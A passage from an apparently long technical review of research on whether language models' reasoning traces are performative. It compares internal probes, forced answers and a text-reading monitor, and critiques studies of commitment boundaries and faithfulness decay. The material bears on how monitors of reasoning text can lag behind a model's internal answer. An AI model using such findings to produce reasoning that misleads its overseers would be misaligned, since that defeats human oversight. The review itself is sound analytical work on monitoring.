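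If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over a trace while the monitor's rises from 0.15 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.80, so the rate is 0.65. The rate is zero if both rise from 0.30 to 0.90, but also if the probe rises from 0.50 to 1.00 and the monitor from 0.20 to 0.70, even though the probe is then ahead by 0.30 throughout. A low rate therefore means that the two curves have similar slopes, even if there is a constant gap between them. The rate also doesn't measure the share of the trace that is performative.

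| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate on easy questions is about 35 times the rate on hard ones for R1, but less than twice as high for GPT-OSS. The contrast between performative reasoning on MMLU and genuine reasoning on GPQA is therefore much clearer for R1. GPT-OSS's probe transfers weakly to GPQA, but this can't fully explain its smaller ratio, since the forced answers give a similar result. GPT-OSS's traces have fewer steps, though, which makes its curves noisier.

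A less cautious monitor would probably lower the rates on MMLU. It would be less likely to remove the difference between the two datasets, because both were evaluated with the same monitor and instructions.

Results from a different method give some support to the general finding but suggest that difficulty explains only part of it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers and so needs no trained probe. At each step of a trace, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal probability barely changed as the text continued.

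Agreement on GPQA-Diamond was between 0.70 and 0.81 for all nine models, which fits the finding that text and answer develop together there. Agreement was lowest on ProsQA, a set of planning problems rather than recall questions, at 0.04 to 0.37. The measure is rough because a trace that mentions the correct option while going through all four may count as having reached it.

### Smaller models

If easy questions produce performative reasoning because the model can recall the answer, a weaker model should depend more on its trace to answer the same questions. Boppana and colleagues tested this on four distilled versions of R1, which are smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's output. They left out GPQA-Diamond because it was too hard for the small models.

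| Model | Attention-probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.38% |
| 7 billion | 64.46% |
| 14 billion | 71.81% |
| 32 billion | 73.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 87.98% |

As the models get larger, the answer becomes decodable earlier. The gap between probe and monitor also widens, especially in the first half of the trace. Both trends fit the prediction. However, R1 differs from the distilled models in architecture and training as well as size, so the last step in the table does not isolate the effect of size. Probe training was also unstable. Probes at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed to decode the answer at all, which Boppana and colleagues think may be a training problem. A lower score could therefore reflect a worse probe rather than a model that reaches its answer later.

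Li and colleagues found no such trend on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their agreement scores for Qwen2.5 models were 0.90 at 7 billion parameters, 0.19 at 14 billion and 0.90 at 32 billion.

In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, when the model should have been closer to its answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may give an answer that fits its current reasoning rather than the one it would eventually give. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models, the probe was much more accurate than the forced answer, so decoding an answer early is poor evidence that these models already favor it.

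### Two traces

Two of R1's MMLU traces illustrate the difference between performative and genuine reasoning. In one, the question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B is more than 90% as soon as the question ends, and it does not change while R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times.

The other question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple (a fixed list of values) that starts with 'abcd'. The line prints the first value in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3, where print needs parentheses. At first the probe predicts B, the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90% as R1 works through the options. At step 38, R1 states that the question is about Python 3 and corrects its reasoning, and the probe's prediction shifts sharply to C.

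The Python trace is a clear case in which an answer that looked settled was not. A program that stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 90% would have returned B. (Boppana and colleagues do use their probes to stop traces early, and put the saving on MMLU at up to 80% of tokens in the published abstract but 68% in the Goodfire summary.)

The trace does not show whether writing the realization changed the model's answer or whether the answer had already changed. The probe reads hidden states that reflect the text, so in either case its prediction would probably shift toward C once the text began to favour C. Han and colleagues later tested whether answer probes detect a decision or only the option that the text is about to mention.

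### Do inflection points occur when the model is uncertain?

To see whether the Python trace was typical, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the inflection points in every trace, which were backtracking ("No, that's wrong"), sudden realizations ("I see now") and reconsiderations ("But wait"). They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

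| Inflection points per step | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1's always-confident traces have 2 inflection points per 100 steps, and its other traces have 4.5. All three kinds of inflection are less common in confident traces from both models. This supports Boppana and colleagues' view that reconsideration often tracks uncertainty, because the rate should not depend on the probe's confidence if the models wrote "wait" purely out of habit.

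But a twofold difference does not support the abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that the always-confident traces contain about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all inflection points. For GPT-OSS, the shares are about 16% and 10%. Most inflection points fall in the other traces, but so do most steps. The Goodfire summary, which reports "half as many" inflections in confident responses, is closer to the data.

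The comparison described in the abstract also differs from the one in the table. The "other" traces are all those in which the probe was below 90% at some point, and many of them may contain no large shift. For example, the probe could stay at 85% throughout or climb slowly from 40% to 95%.

Even the twofold difference is hard to interpret, partly because hard questions may cause both low confidence and more rechecking, even if the two are unrelated within a single attempt. Bulut found that problem difficulty could similarly produce a high score for correctness probes. Comparing several traces of the same question would help rule this out.

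Boppana and colleagues also sorted the traces in a somewhat circular way. They used the probe's confidence over the whole trace, including the steps after each inflection point. If R1 writes "wait, that's wrong", the hidden states will reflect those words and the probe's confidence may drop, which moves the trace out of the confident group. Sorting traces by the probe's confidence before the first inflection point would avoid this.

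The labels may also be biased. Gemini's instructions were to "only flag genuine course changes", not ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so it might not flag a routine "wait, let me double-check" that confirms the same answer. Such a passage would be performative in a confident trace, so the table may understate how often these passages occur there.

### Which comes first, the shift or the reconsideration?

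If inflection points reflect changes in the model's leaning, they should occur close to those changes. Boppana and colleagues defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. They asked whether inflection points were more common in the ten steps after a shift than in stretches without one, and whether shifts were more common after inflection points.

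The results differ by model and dataset. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift, which suggests that the text follows a change inside the model. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and shifts were not much more likely after inflection points on either dataset. For GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before shifts on both datasets, which would be expected if writing the reconsideration helped change the answer. But GPT-OSS's reconsiderations were also more common after shifts on MMLU, while its inflection points were less common after shifts on GPQA-Diamond.

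Even the stronger associations have many exceptions. In GPT-OSS's MMLU traces, a reconsideration appeared within ten steps of 59% of the shifts, but also in 35% of the stretches without a shift. Reconsiderations are so frequent in this model that one will often follow a shift by coincidence.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis with windows of 1 to 100 steps and with smaller and larger shifts, and the pattern changed substantially. For R1, shifts predicted inflection points most strongly with shifts of 50 points and windows of 2 to 10 steps. Inflection points either did not predict shifts or predicted fewer of them, depending on the settings. For GPT-OSS, shifts predicted inflection points mainly within a single step, and under some settings inflection points also predicted shifts. With so many combinations of settings, a few high ratios could arise by chance. Boppana and colleagues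 accept that shifts and inflection points have no consistent local relationship, so their argument that reconsideration tracks uncertainty depends on the comparison between whole traces.

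## The step after which a forced answer stops changing

A shift in a probe's prediction does not show that the model's own answer has changed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the forced answer itself, sentence by sentence, in three open reasoning models. Usually one sentence raised the model's confidence far more than any other, and confidence stayed high from then on. They call that sentence the commitment boundary, and they call the steps after it epiphenomenal because those steps barely change the forced answer's probability. Their data are good evidence that the answer often settles well before the trace ends, but much weaker evidence that the later steps have no influence on it.

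### Finding the boundary

The models are Qwen3-14B, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the GPT-OSS model that Boppana and colleagues studied. The questions come from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond.

Scalena and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, close the reasoning block and append "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model completes with its most probable tokens. They also force an answer with no trace and with the full trace. A program checks whether each forced answer is equivalent to the one after the full trace, so 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same. This comparison does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

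Each forced answer has a confidence, which is the probability of a single token at the start of the answer. If p₀ is the confidence with no trace and pₙ the confidence after all n sentences, the threshold lies midway between them:

threshold = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

A sentence is a no-guess if the confidence after it is at or below the threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the sentence is a final-guess when the forced answer matches the one after the full trace, and a mid-guess when it does not. The boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence over the previous one. Here are invented readings for a six-sentence trace on the television problem.

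| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (B) | 0.30 | | No-guess |
| 1 | (B) | 0.32 | +0.02 | No-guess |
| 2 | (B) | 0.35 | +0.03 | No-guess |
| 3 | (D) | 0.92 | +0.57 | Final-guess |
| 4 | (D) | 0.94 | +0.02 | Final-guess |
| 5 | (D) | 0.93 | −0.01 | Final-guess |
| 6 | (D) | 0.95 | +0.02 | Final-guess |

The threshold is 0.30 + 0.65/2 = 0.625, and the largest jump puts the boundary at step 3 of 6.

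The paper defines confidence in the main text as the probability of the model's top-ranked token, but in an appendix as the probability of the eventual answer's first token. The choice can move the boundary. Suppose that after the second sentence the model gave (B) a probability of 0.80 and (D) 0.05. Under the first definition, confidence jumps by 0.48 at sentence 2 and by 0.12 at sentence 3, so the boundary falls on a wrong guess. Under the second, the jump comes at sentence 3, when (D) rises from 0.05 to 0.92. Mid-guesses only make sense under the first definition, but only the second guarantees that the largest jump is toward the eventual answer. In practice, nearly all sentences after the boundary are final-guesses, so the two definitions probably agree in most traces.

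### How early it comes

Answers from gpt-oss-20b tend to appear abruptly. Across 3,119 traces, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9). On MATH-500, most of the model's confidences were close to either the no-trace level or the full-trace level.

The boundary often came after only 13 to 23% of the tokens in gemma's traces, but after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasised difficulty. But these percentages depend both on how soon a model finds its answer and on how much it writes afterwards. A model that needs 200 tokens to reach an answer has a boundary at 20% if it then rechecks for 800 tokens, and at 50% if it rechecks for 200. Gemma's boundaries might come early only because it rechecks more.

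The share of reasoning written after the boundary also depends on how the boundary is defined. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, but they placed the boundary at the last change of answer instead of the largest jump in confidence. On mathematics problems with mostly numeric answers, gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort wrote 25% of its reasoning tokens after the last change. At the same setting, Scalena and colleagues found 32 to 57% after the largest jump. The two studies used different questions and selected traces differently, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

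The position of the last change is sensitive to noise. In those numeric traces, the forced answer changed 14 times on average, often for only a sentence or two. When Datta and colleagues counted only answers that persisted for several sentences, the average fell to 2.7 changes, and 28% of tokens came after the last change. Their headline finding is that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions, but this average combines very different tasks. The answer changed in about 2% of traces when the model had to select a software tool and in about 80% on the numeric problems.

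Agents that choose a move (up, down, left or right) show a similar pattern. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before it settled, and a median of 50.6% of the trace came after it settled. Sentences describing the surroundings made up 68% of the text before that point and 29% after.

### Confident answers that do not last

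The television trace had no mid-guesses, but many real traces do. Of the 4,366 traces that gpt-oss-20b generated for MATH-500, 1,789 (41%) contained at least one, as did 409 of 626 (65%) on GPQA-Diamond. Mid-guesses on MATH-500 had an average probability of 0.69, so these preferences were more than marginal. Scalena and colleagues take them as evidence that the model really weighs different hypotheses before the boundary.

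Traces with more mid-guesses were also longer. On MATH-500, the median length was 428 tokens for traces with no mid-guess, 609 for those with one and 904 for those with two or more. This fits the idea that the extra text goes into choosing between answers, but a longer trace also has more sentences where a mid-guess could occur.

Some mid-guesses may be intermediate values rather than answers the model is considering. For example, a model forced to answer partway through computing 21 + 56 − 7 = 70 may return 21 because that is the latest number it has. Scalena and colleagues report that gemma often returns intermediate numbers like this on AIME. They also found that different gpt-oss-20b traces for the same MATH-500 problem share most of their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. This could happen either because the model keeps considering the same wrong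 answers or because every solution passes through the same intermediate values. Checking whether the model ever proposes the mid-guess as an answer in the text of its trace would help distinguish these explanations.

### Can a probe find the boundary?

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to predict each sentence's stage from hidden states. The probe reads the last token of the current sentence and of recent ones, and the boundary counts as passed when the probe predicts final-guess twice in a row. They trained it on half of the MATH-500 questions, and the results below are for held-out ones.

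| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-14B | gemma-4-26B-A4B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 92% | 98% | 62% |
| Too early | 6% | 2% | 16% |
| Never detected | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Exactly at the boundary | 27% | 4% | 15% |
| Median delay, as a share of the trace | 9% | 19% | 30% |

They define "detected" as at most two sentences after the boundary, but the delays seem too long for that. If 98% of Qwen3-14B's detections came within two sentences, a median delay of 19% would require traces of only about ten sentences. In their more detailed results, the rates for detected, too early and never detected add up to about 100%, which suggests that "detected" includes every detection after the boundary, however late. If so, the probes can usually detect that the boundary has passed but do not locate it precisely.

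The gemma probe detected only 62% of boundaries on the dataset it was trained on, a weak result that conflicts with other reported figures. An appendix lists 95% detection and no misses for the selected gemma probe on the same dataset, and the probe detected 98 to 99% of boundaries on the three datasets it was not trained on. One set of figures may come from different settings or contain an error. For the other two models, detection on new datasets ranged from 69 to 98%, and up to 21% of detections came too early.

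Scalena and colleagues describe the stages as linearly decodable, but their probe is not fully linear, because it sets negative values to zero before the final weighted sum. More importantly, they have no text-only baseline, and the boundary sentence may state the answer. A recheck that follows an openly stated answer can be epiphenomenal without being performative, because it conceals nothing.

### How much follows from the definitions

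The stage labels rely on hindsight, because whether a recheck falls before or after the boundary depends on its result. Suppose a model is confident of (B), writes "wait" and rechecks. If it finds a mistake and switches to (D) for the rest of the trace, (B) is labeled a mid-guess and the boundary normally falls at or after the correction. If the recheck confirms (B), the boundary falls before the recheck, which is then labeled epiphenomenal.

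Scalena and colleagues title one section "All meaningful reasoning precedes the commitment boundary". If "meaningful" means that the reasoning changes the answer, the claim is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't help someone reading an unfinished trace predict whether the next "wait" will change the answer. A more useful finding for that reader is that 41% of MATH-500 traces had a confident answer that did not last, which suggests that confidence alone is a poor sign that the answer is final.

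Scalena and colleagues report that confidence never fell below the threshold after the boundary in any of their traces. The definitions don't guarantee this. For example, if the confidences were 0.30, 0.85, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, the largest jump would be at the first sentence, but confidence would then fall below the threshold of 0.625. The definitions also don't guarantee that the boundary comes well before the end.

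The choice of traces helps, however. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces if the model could already answer correctly without one, or if the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This has three effects:

- Every remaining trace has a substantial rise in confidence somewhere, which makes a large jump more likely.
- The sample leaves out questions the model can answer immediately. In Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice data, gpt-oss-20b's forced answer never changed in about half of the traces at medium effort. Including such traces would probably make the answer seem to settle even earlier.
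- The filter should remove nearly all traces that end on a wrong answer, including any in which late reasoning talked the model out of a right one. Those are the clearest cases of harmful late reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the eventual one, as 420 and 49 can. This affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma's AIME traces. They acknowledge that their filters favour problems on which the trace helps and answers that are easy to tell apart by their first token.

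### Corrupting the numbers before and after the boundary

Cutting a trace short cannot show how the later text affects the answer when it is present, so Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5, then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they corrupted numbers up to the boundary and deleted everything after it.

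| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives: up to the boundary | Answer survives: after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The large difference fits the view that the answer depends mainly on the earlier text, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. When the errors come after the boundary, the entire original derivation is still in the context, whereas when they come before it, there is no later text that might restate the answer or repeat the calculation correctly. A fairer comparison would corrupt the early numbers and leave the later text in place. If the answer then survived in, say, 85% of runs instead of 61%, the later text, which is supposed to have no effect on the answer, would be supporting it.

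Even with this advantage, the answer changed in 5% of runs when 20% of the later numbers were wrong, and in 28% when half were. This contradicts the paper's stronger claim that after the boundary "no subsequent reasoning can alter its final answer". Later text can alter the answer if it differs enough from what the model originally wrote.

It is less clear how the corrupted text changes the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers, so corruption can turn "the answer is 70" into "the answer is 73", and the model may simply copy the new number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer rather than the calculation behind it. But if the model only copied, corrupting half of the later numbers would probably change more than 28% of answers. Copying may also explain part of the damage before the boundary, because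 the sentence at which confidence jumps probably often contains the answer or the last calculation needed for it. Corrupting only the numbers outside statements of the answer would separate copying from reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues took the method of changing numbers from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which reports different results. That paper uses the method to score each step by its causal effect on the answer. Many steps have almost no effect, including some in which the model verifies its own work. But steps with large and small effects alternate throughout the trace, and later steps are on average more likely to have a large effect. This pattern doesn't fit a single point after which no step affects the answer, although averaging over whole traces could hide such a point in some of them.

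### A study of declining influence

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) also reports a point after which steps contribute little. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are instruction-tuned and do not write long reasoning traces. The tasks are grade-school word problems (GSM8K), logical deductions (PrOntoQA) and tracking nested brackets (Dyck-n), with 100 examples of each.

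Ye and colleagues put an error into one step, delete all later steps and measure how much of the correct answer's lead disappears:

influence = 100 × (clean lead − corrupted lead) / |clean lead|.

The lead is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, meaning the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

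They call the step with the highest average influence the "reasoning horizon." They state in the abstract that it consistently falls 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, but the results in their table are less consistent.

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

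Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70 and 85%. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so no later step could have less influence. Some step must have the highest score, just as some step must have the largest jump in confidence, so finding that step is not evidence that influence declines afterward.

The most striking case is Gemma on PrOntoQA, which answered 99% of questions correctly even though errors in its reasoning raised its confidence, with an average influence of −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out the answer without using the chain. The wording of their corruptions may be a simpler explanation. One replaces "Every wumpus is a zumpus" with "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" might push a model toward "False", which would help it whenever "False" was the correct answer.

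Ye and colleagues recognise that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough. The second explanation is close to what Scalena and colleagues mean by a boundary, but the two results should not be combined. The chains in Ye and colleagues' study list successive intermediate steps, and the model never doubts a finished answer in them. They can show how influence varies along a derivation, but not whether a recheck can change its result.

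### Forcing an answer and letting the model continue

Scalena and colleagues note that the phrase used to force an answer is itself an intervention, because it makes the model commit to an answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. They also generate only the most probable answer, so they could miss a step that shifts probability between answers without changing which one is most probable.

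It is also hard to tell from forced answers which sentence caused a jump. In the television trace, the jump toward (D) would come after "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072", which would make the calculation look like the cause. But the sentence before it, "Wait, that is 24% of the owners", may have made the multiplication almost inevitable.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring a sentence's effect, using 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems. When the researchers forced an answer 100 times before and after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers most. They then let the model finish the trace 100 times, with the original sentence or with one that meant something different. By this second measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, had more effect than calculations. So the commitment boundary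 marks when the answer becomes available, but the sentence that led the model there may come earlier.

Letting the model continue is also the better test of whether an answer is stable. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. They found 379 traces with a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens and sampled four new continuations from the first such point in each. In 348 of the traces (92%), all four continuations ended on a correct answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, with most of the losses on a few problems. This supports the view that correct answers are usually stable once the model can give them, without relying on labels assigned in hindsight. The experiment did not test wrong forced answers, which further reasoning could fix.

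But the reasoning after a forced answer stabilizes can still correct errors. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a passage that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately, it was correct only 32% of the time and matched the inserted answer 64% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended on the correct answer 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the insertion. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when stronger models take over a weaker model's incorrect partial trace. They often recover if they can keep reasoning, but their immediate answers often repeat the mistake.

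In these experiments, the text after the error brought the model back to the right answer. The corruption test on gpt-oss-20b could not detect this kind of repair because it forced an answer without letting the model write anything new. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the tokens after the boundary are useless. They measured only the effect on a forced answer, and suggest that the later text might help the model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions.

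## Tasks whose answer cannot be decoded until the last steps

On some tasks, a probe finds almost no sign of the eventual answer until the model has worked through every step, whereas in Scalena and colleagues' traces the forced answer often settled well before the end. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared tasks of this kind with questions that mostly test knowledge, where a rough signal of the answer appears immediately. They conclude that models plan their answers only a step or two ahead. Their evidence is good on counting problems and weaker on knowledge questions.

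### Tele-Lens

Xu and colleagues call their probe Tele-Lens. It works like the logit lens, except that the hidden state first passes through a small trained adapter:

h′ = GELU(hA)B,

p = softmax(h′L).

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers in the larger of the two models. The matrix A compresses it to 256 numbers, GELU (a smooth function that suppresses negative values) makes the probe nonlinear, and B expands the result back to 5,120 numbers. L is the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Training changes only A and B. The adapter is "low-rank" because everything passes through the 256 numbers in the middle.

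A separate adapter for each layer learns to predict the eventual answer from the hidden state of a single token anywhere in the trace. Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, each identified by one token, such as "even" or "B". Each adapter has about 2.6 million weights, which gives it far more capacity than a linear probe, so its failure to find an answer is more informative than a linear probe's would be.

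### Twelve tasks and two models

The first group of tasks requires explicit step-by-step procedures:

- **Parity:** Does a given digit occur an even or odd number of times in a sequence of 5 to 100 digits?
- **Cycle:** Given a shuffled list of arrows between points, can you get from one point to another? The arrows form either one loop or two separate loops.
- **Subsum:** What is the last digit of the largest sum you can make from a list without using two neighbouring numbers? For 2, 4, 6, the best sum is 2 + 6 = 8. If another 6 follows, it is 4 + 6 = 10, so the answer changes from 8 to 0.

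The second group contains mathematics and logic problems, where the steps are less explicit. The third contains questions about knowledge or a given text. Xu and colleagues turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong options.

Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's traces average about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on planning, because its training should make its reasoning on these tasks more stable and decisive.

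The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy with its reasoning mode switched off and on.

| Group | Task | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps | Parity | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| | Cycle | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| | Subsum | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| Mathematics and logic | GSM8K | 49.0% | 97.9% |
| | MATH | 39.3% | 97.7% |
| | AIME | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| | MuSR (deduction from stories) | 55.8% | 65.5% |
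| | ZebraLogic | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| Knowledge and text | CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| | MMLU | 78.8% | 91.4% |
| | QuALITY (questions about a text) | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| | GPQA | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Guessing gets 50% on parity and cycle and 10% on subsum, so the model can't do any of the three without writing out its reasoning. It can answer most of the knowledge questions correctly without doing so.

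### Parity, one digit at a time

Take the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 and ask whether the number of ones is even or odd.

| Digit counted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running parity | odd | odd | even | odd |

After three digits the running parity is even, but the answer is odd. If the last digit had been 0, the answer would have been even. So the running parity doesn't determine the answer until the model has included the last digit.

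How much it reveals before then depends on how common the target digit is. The running parity matches the final one if an even number of the remaining digits are targets. If each of the k remaining digits is a target with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

½ + ½(1 − 2q)ᵏ.

With one digit left and q = 0.1, the running parity is right 90% of the time. With q = 0.5, it is right only half the time until the last digit is counted. In two examples that Xu and colleagues print, the target makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, although they describe their sequences as random, which might suggest q = 0.1. If these examples are typical, the running parity is nearly useless as an early guess.

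They measured the probability that Tele-Lens gave the eventual answer right after the model counted each of the last few digits:

| Position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained on the tasks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The value at position 0 is the highest probability at any point after the last digit. Position −1 seems to come right after the model counts the last digit, since Xu and colleagues write that the probability converges only at the final counting position.

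The jump at the end is unsurprising, because once a trace contains a complete count, a reader of the text can also work out the answer. The values near 0.5 are more interesting, because the whole sequence is in the prompt from the start. At position −2, the model has only one digit left to count and could look it up and flip the running parity if necessary, but the probe results show no sign that it does so before writing the step.

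The model might hold the answer in the hidden states of other tokens, which Tele-Lens cannot read. This is unlikely at the start of the trace, since Qwen3-32B does no better than guessing when it has to answer parity questions directly. Forcing the model to answer partway through the count would test this at later positions.

For the cycle task, Xu and colleagues show individual traces rather than a table of averages. In these traces, the probe's prediction stays flat until the model has followed a complete path or loop. This task is a less clean example than parity because the way they built it can reveal the answer early. A "yes" example has one loop through all the arrows, while a "no" example has two loops of half that size, so if the model has followed more than half the arrows without returning to its starting point, the answer must be yes, even if it hasn't reached the target yet.

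Han and colleagues also saw a probe's accuracy rise late on a synthetic reasoning task, from chance (18%) halfway through the written reasoning to 57% just before the answer line.

### Why one pass struggles with parity

Changing any single digit from target to non-target, or back, flips the answer between "even" and "odd", so a model that reads all the digits at once can't rely on an approximate count. It can use attention to average the digits, but in a sequence of 100 zeros and ones, 50 ones give an average of 0.50 and 51 give 0.51. The next part of the model has to map 0.50 to "even", 0.51 to "odd", 0.52 to "even" again, and so on.

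Transformers, the type of network behind these models, can represent such a function but have trouble learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that a transformer that fits a function this sensitive must lie in a very steep minimum, where small changes to its weights greatly increase its error. Training tends to favour flatter minima.

Writing the count down replaces this with many easy steps. At each one, the model needs only the previous parity and the next digit, and it flips the parity if the digit is a target. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on a trained transformer's error on new parity examples. The bound grows exponentially with sequence length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes intermediate steps. Because this is an upper bound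 for an idealised form of training, a high value doesn't prove that a real model will fail, but the result fits Qwen3-32B's performance.

### Early signals on knowledge questions

On CommonsenseQA, Tele-Lens becomes much more accurate early in the trace, but on the tasks with explicit steps its accuracy stays flat. This difference resembles the one between MMLU and GPQA in Boppana and colleagues' data. Xu and colleagues argue that the early signal reflects a "vague gist" of the answer that the model gets by matching patterns in the question, rather than a plan it has already carried out internally.

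Their main evidence is a comparison of three accuracies for Qwen3-32B: the probe's best accuracy at the first few tokens, the model's accuracy when answering directly, and its accuracy after reasoning. The probe is the least accurate on almost every task. They argue that if the model had already worked out the answer internally, a probe on the early hidden states should be about as accurate as the model is after reasoning.

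This is reasonable evidence against a complete hidden solution, but it doesn't show that the early answer is vague. A probe's accuracy is a lower bound on what the hidden states contain, and Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, which may also be why Boppana and colleagues' linear probe did so much worse than their attention probe. At the first few tokens, the model is also about to write something like "Okay, let's see", so the answer need not be in a form ready for output. When Qwen3-32B has to answer MMLU questions directly, it gets 79% right, which is too accurate for a vague gist.

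An early answer can also be quite precise. In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), a small Gemma model has to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands. The logit lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, before the model has written "Australia" or anything else. The landmark is outside Canberra, so the lens isn't simply picking up the landmark's own city. The model seems to look up both the country and its capital in a single forward pass. This is only one example, but it suggests that the number of steps matters less than whether they fit into the available layers.

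Xu and colleagues' other tests also support their view. If a model planned its whole trace in advance, its first hidden states should predict the trace's length. They predicted it well only on parity and subsum, where length mostly depends on how many numbers are in the prompt. Predictions were unreliable on the cycle task, where length depends on a path the model has yet to follow. The hidden states also predicted the next couple of tokens much better than later ones, although the 7B model's regular parity and cycle traces were predictable further ahead.

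### Deciding whether to speak

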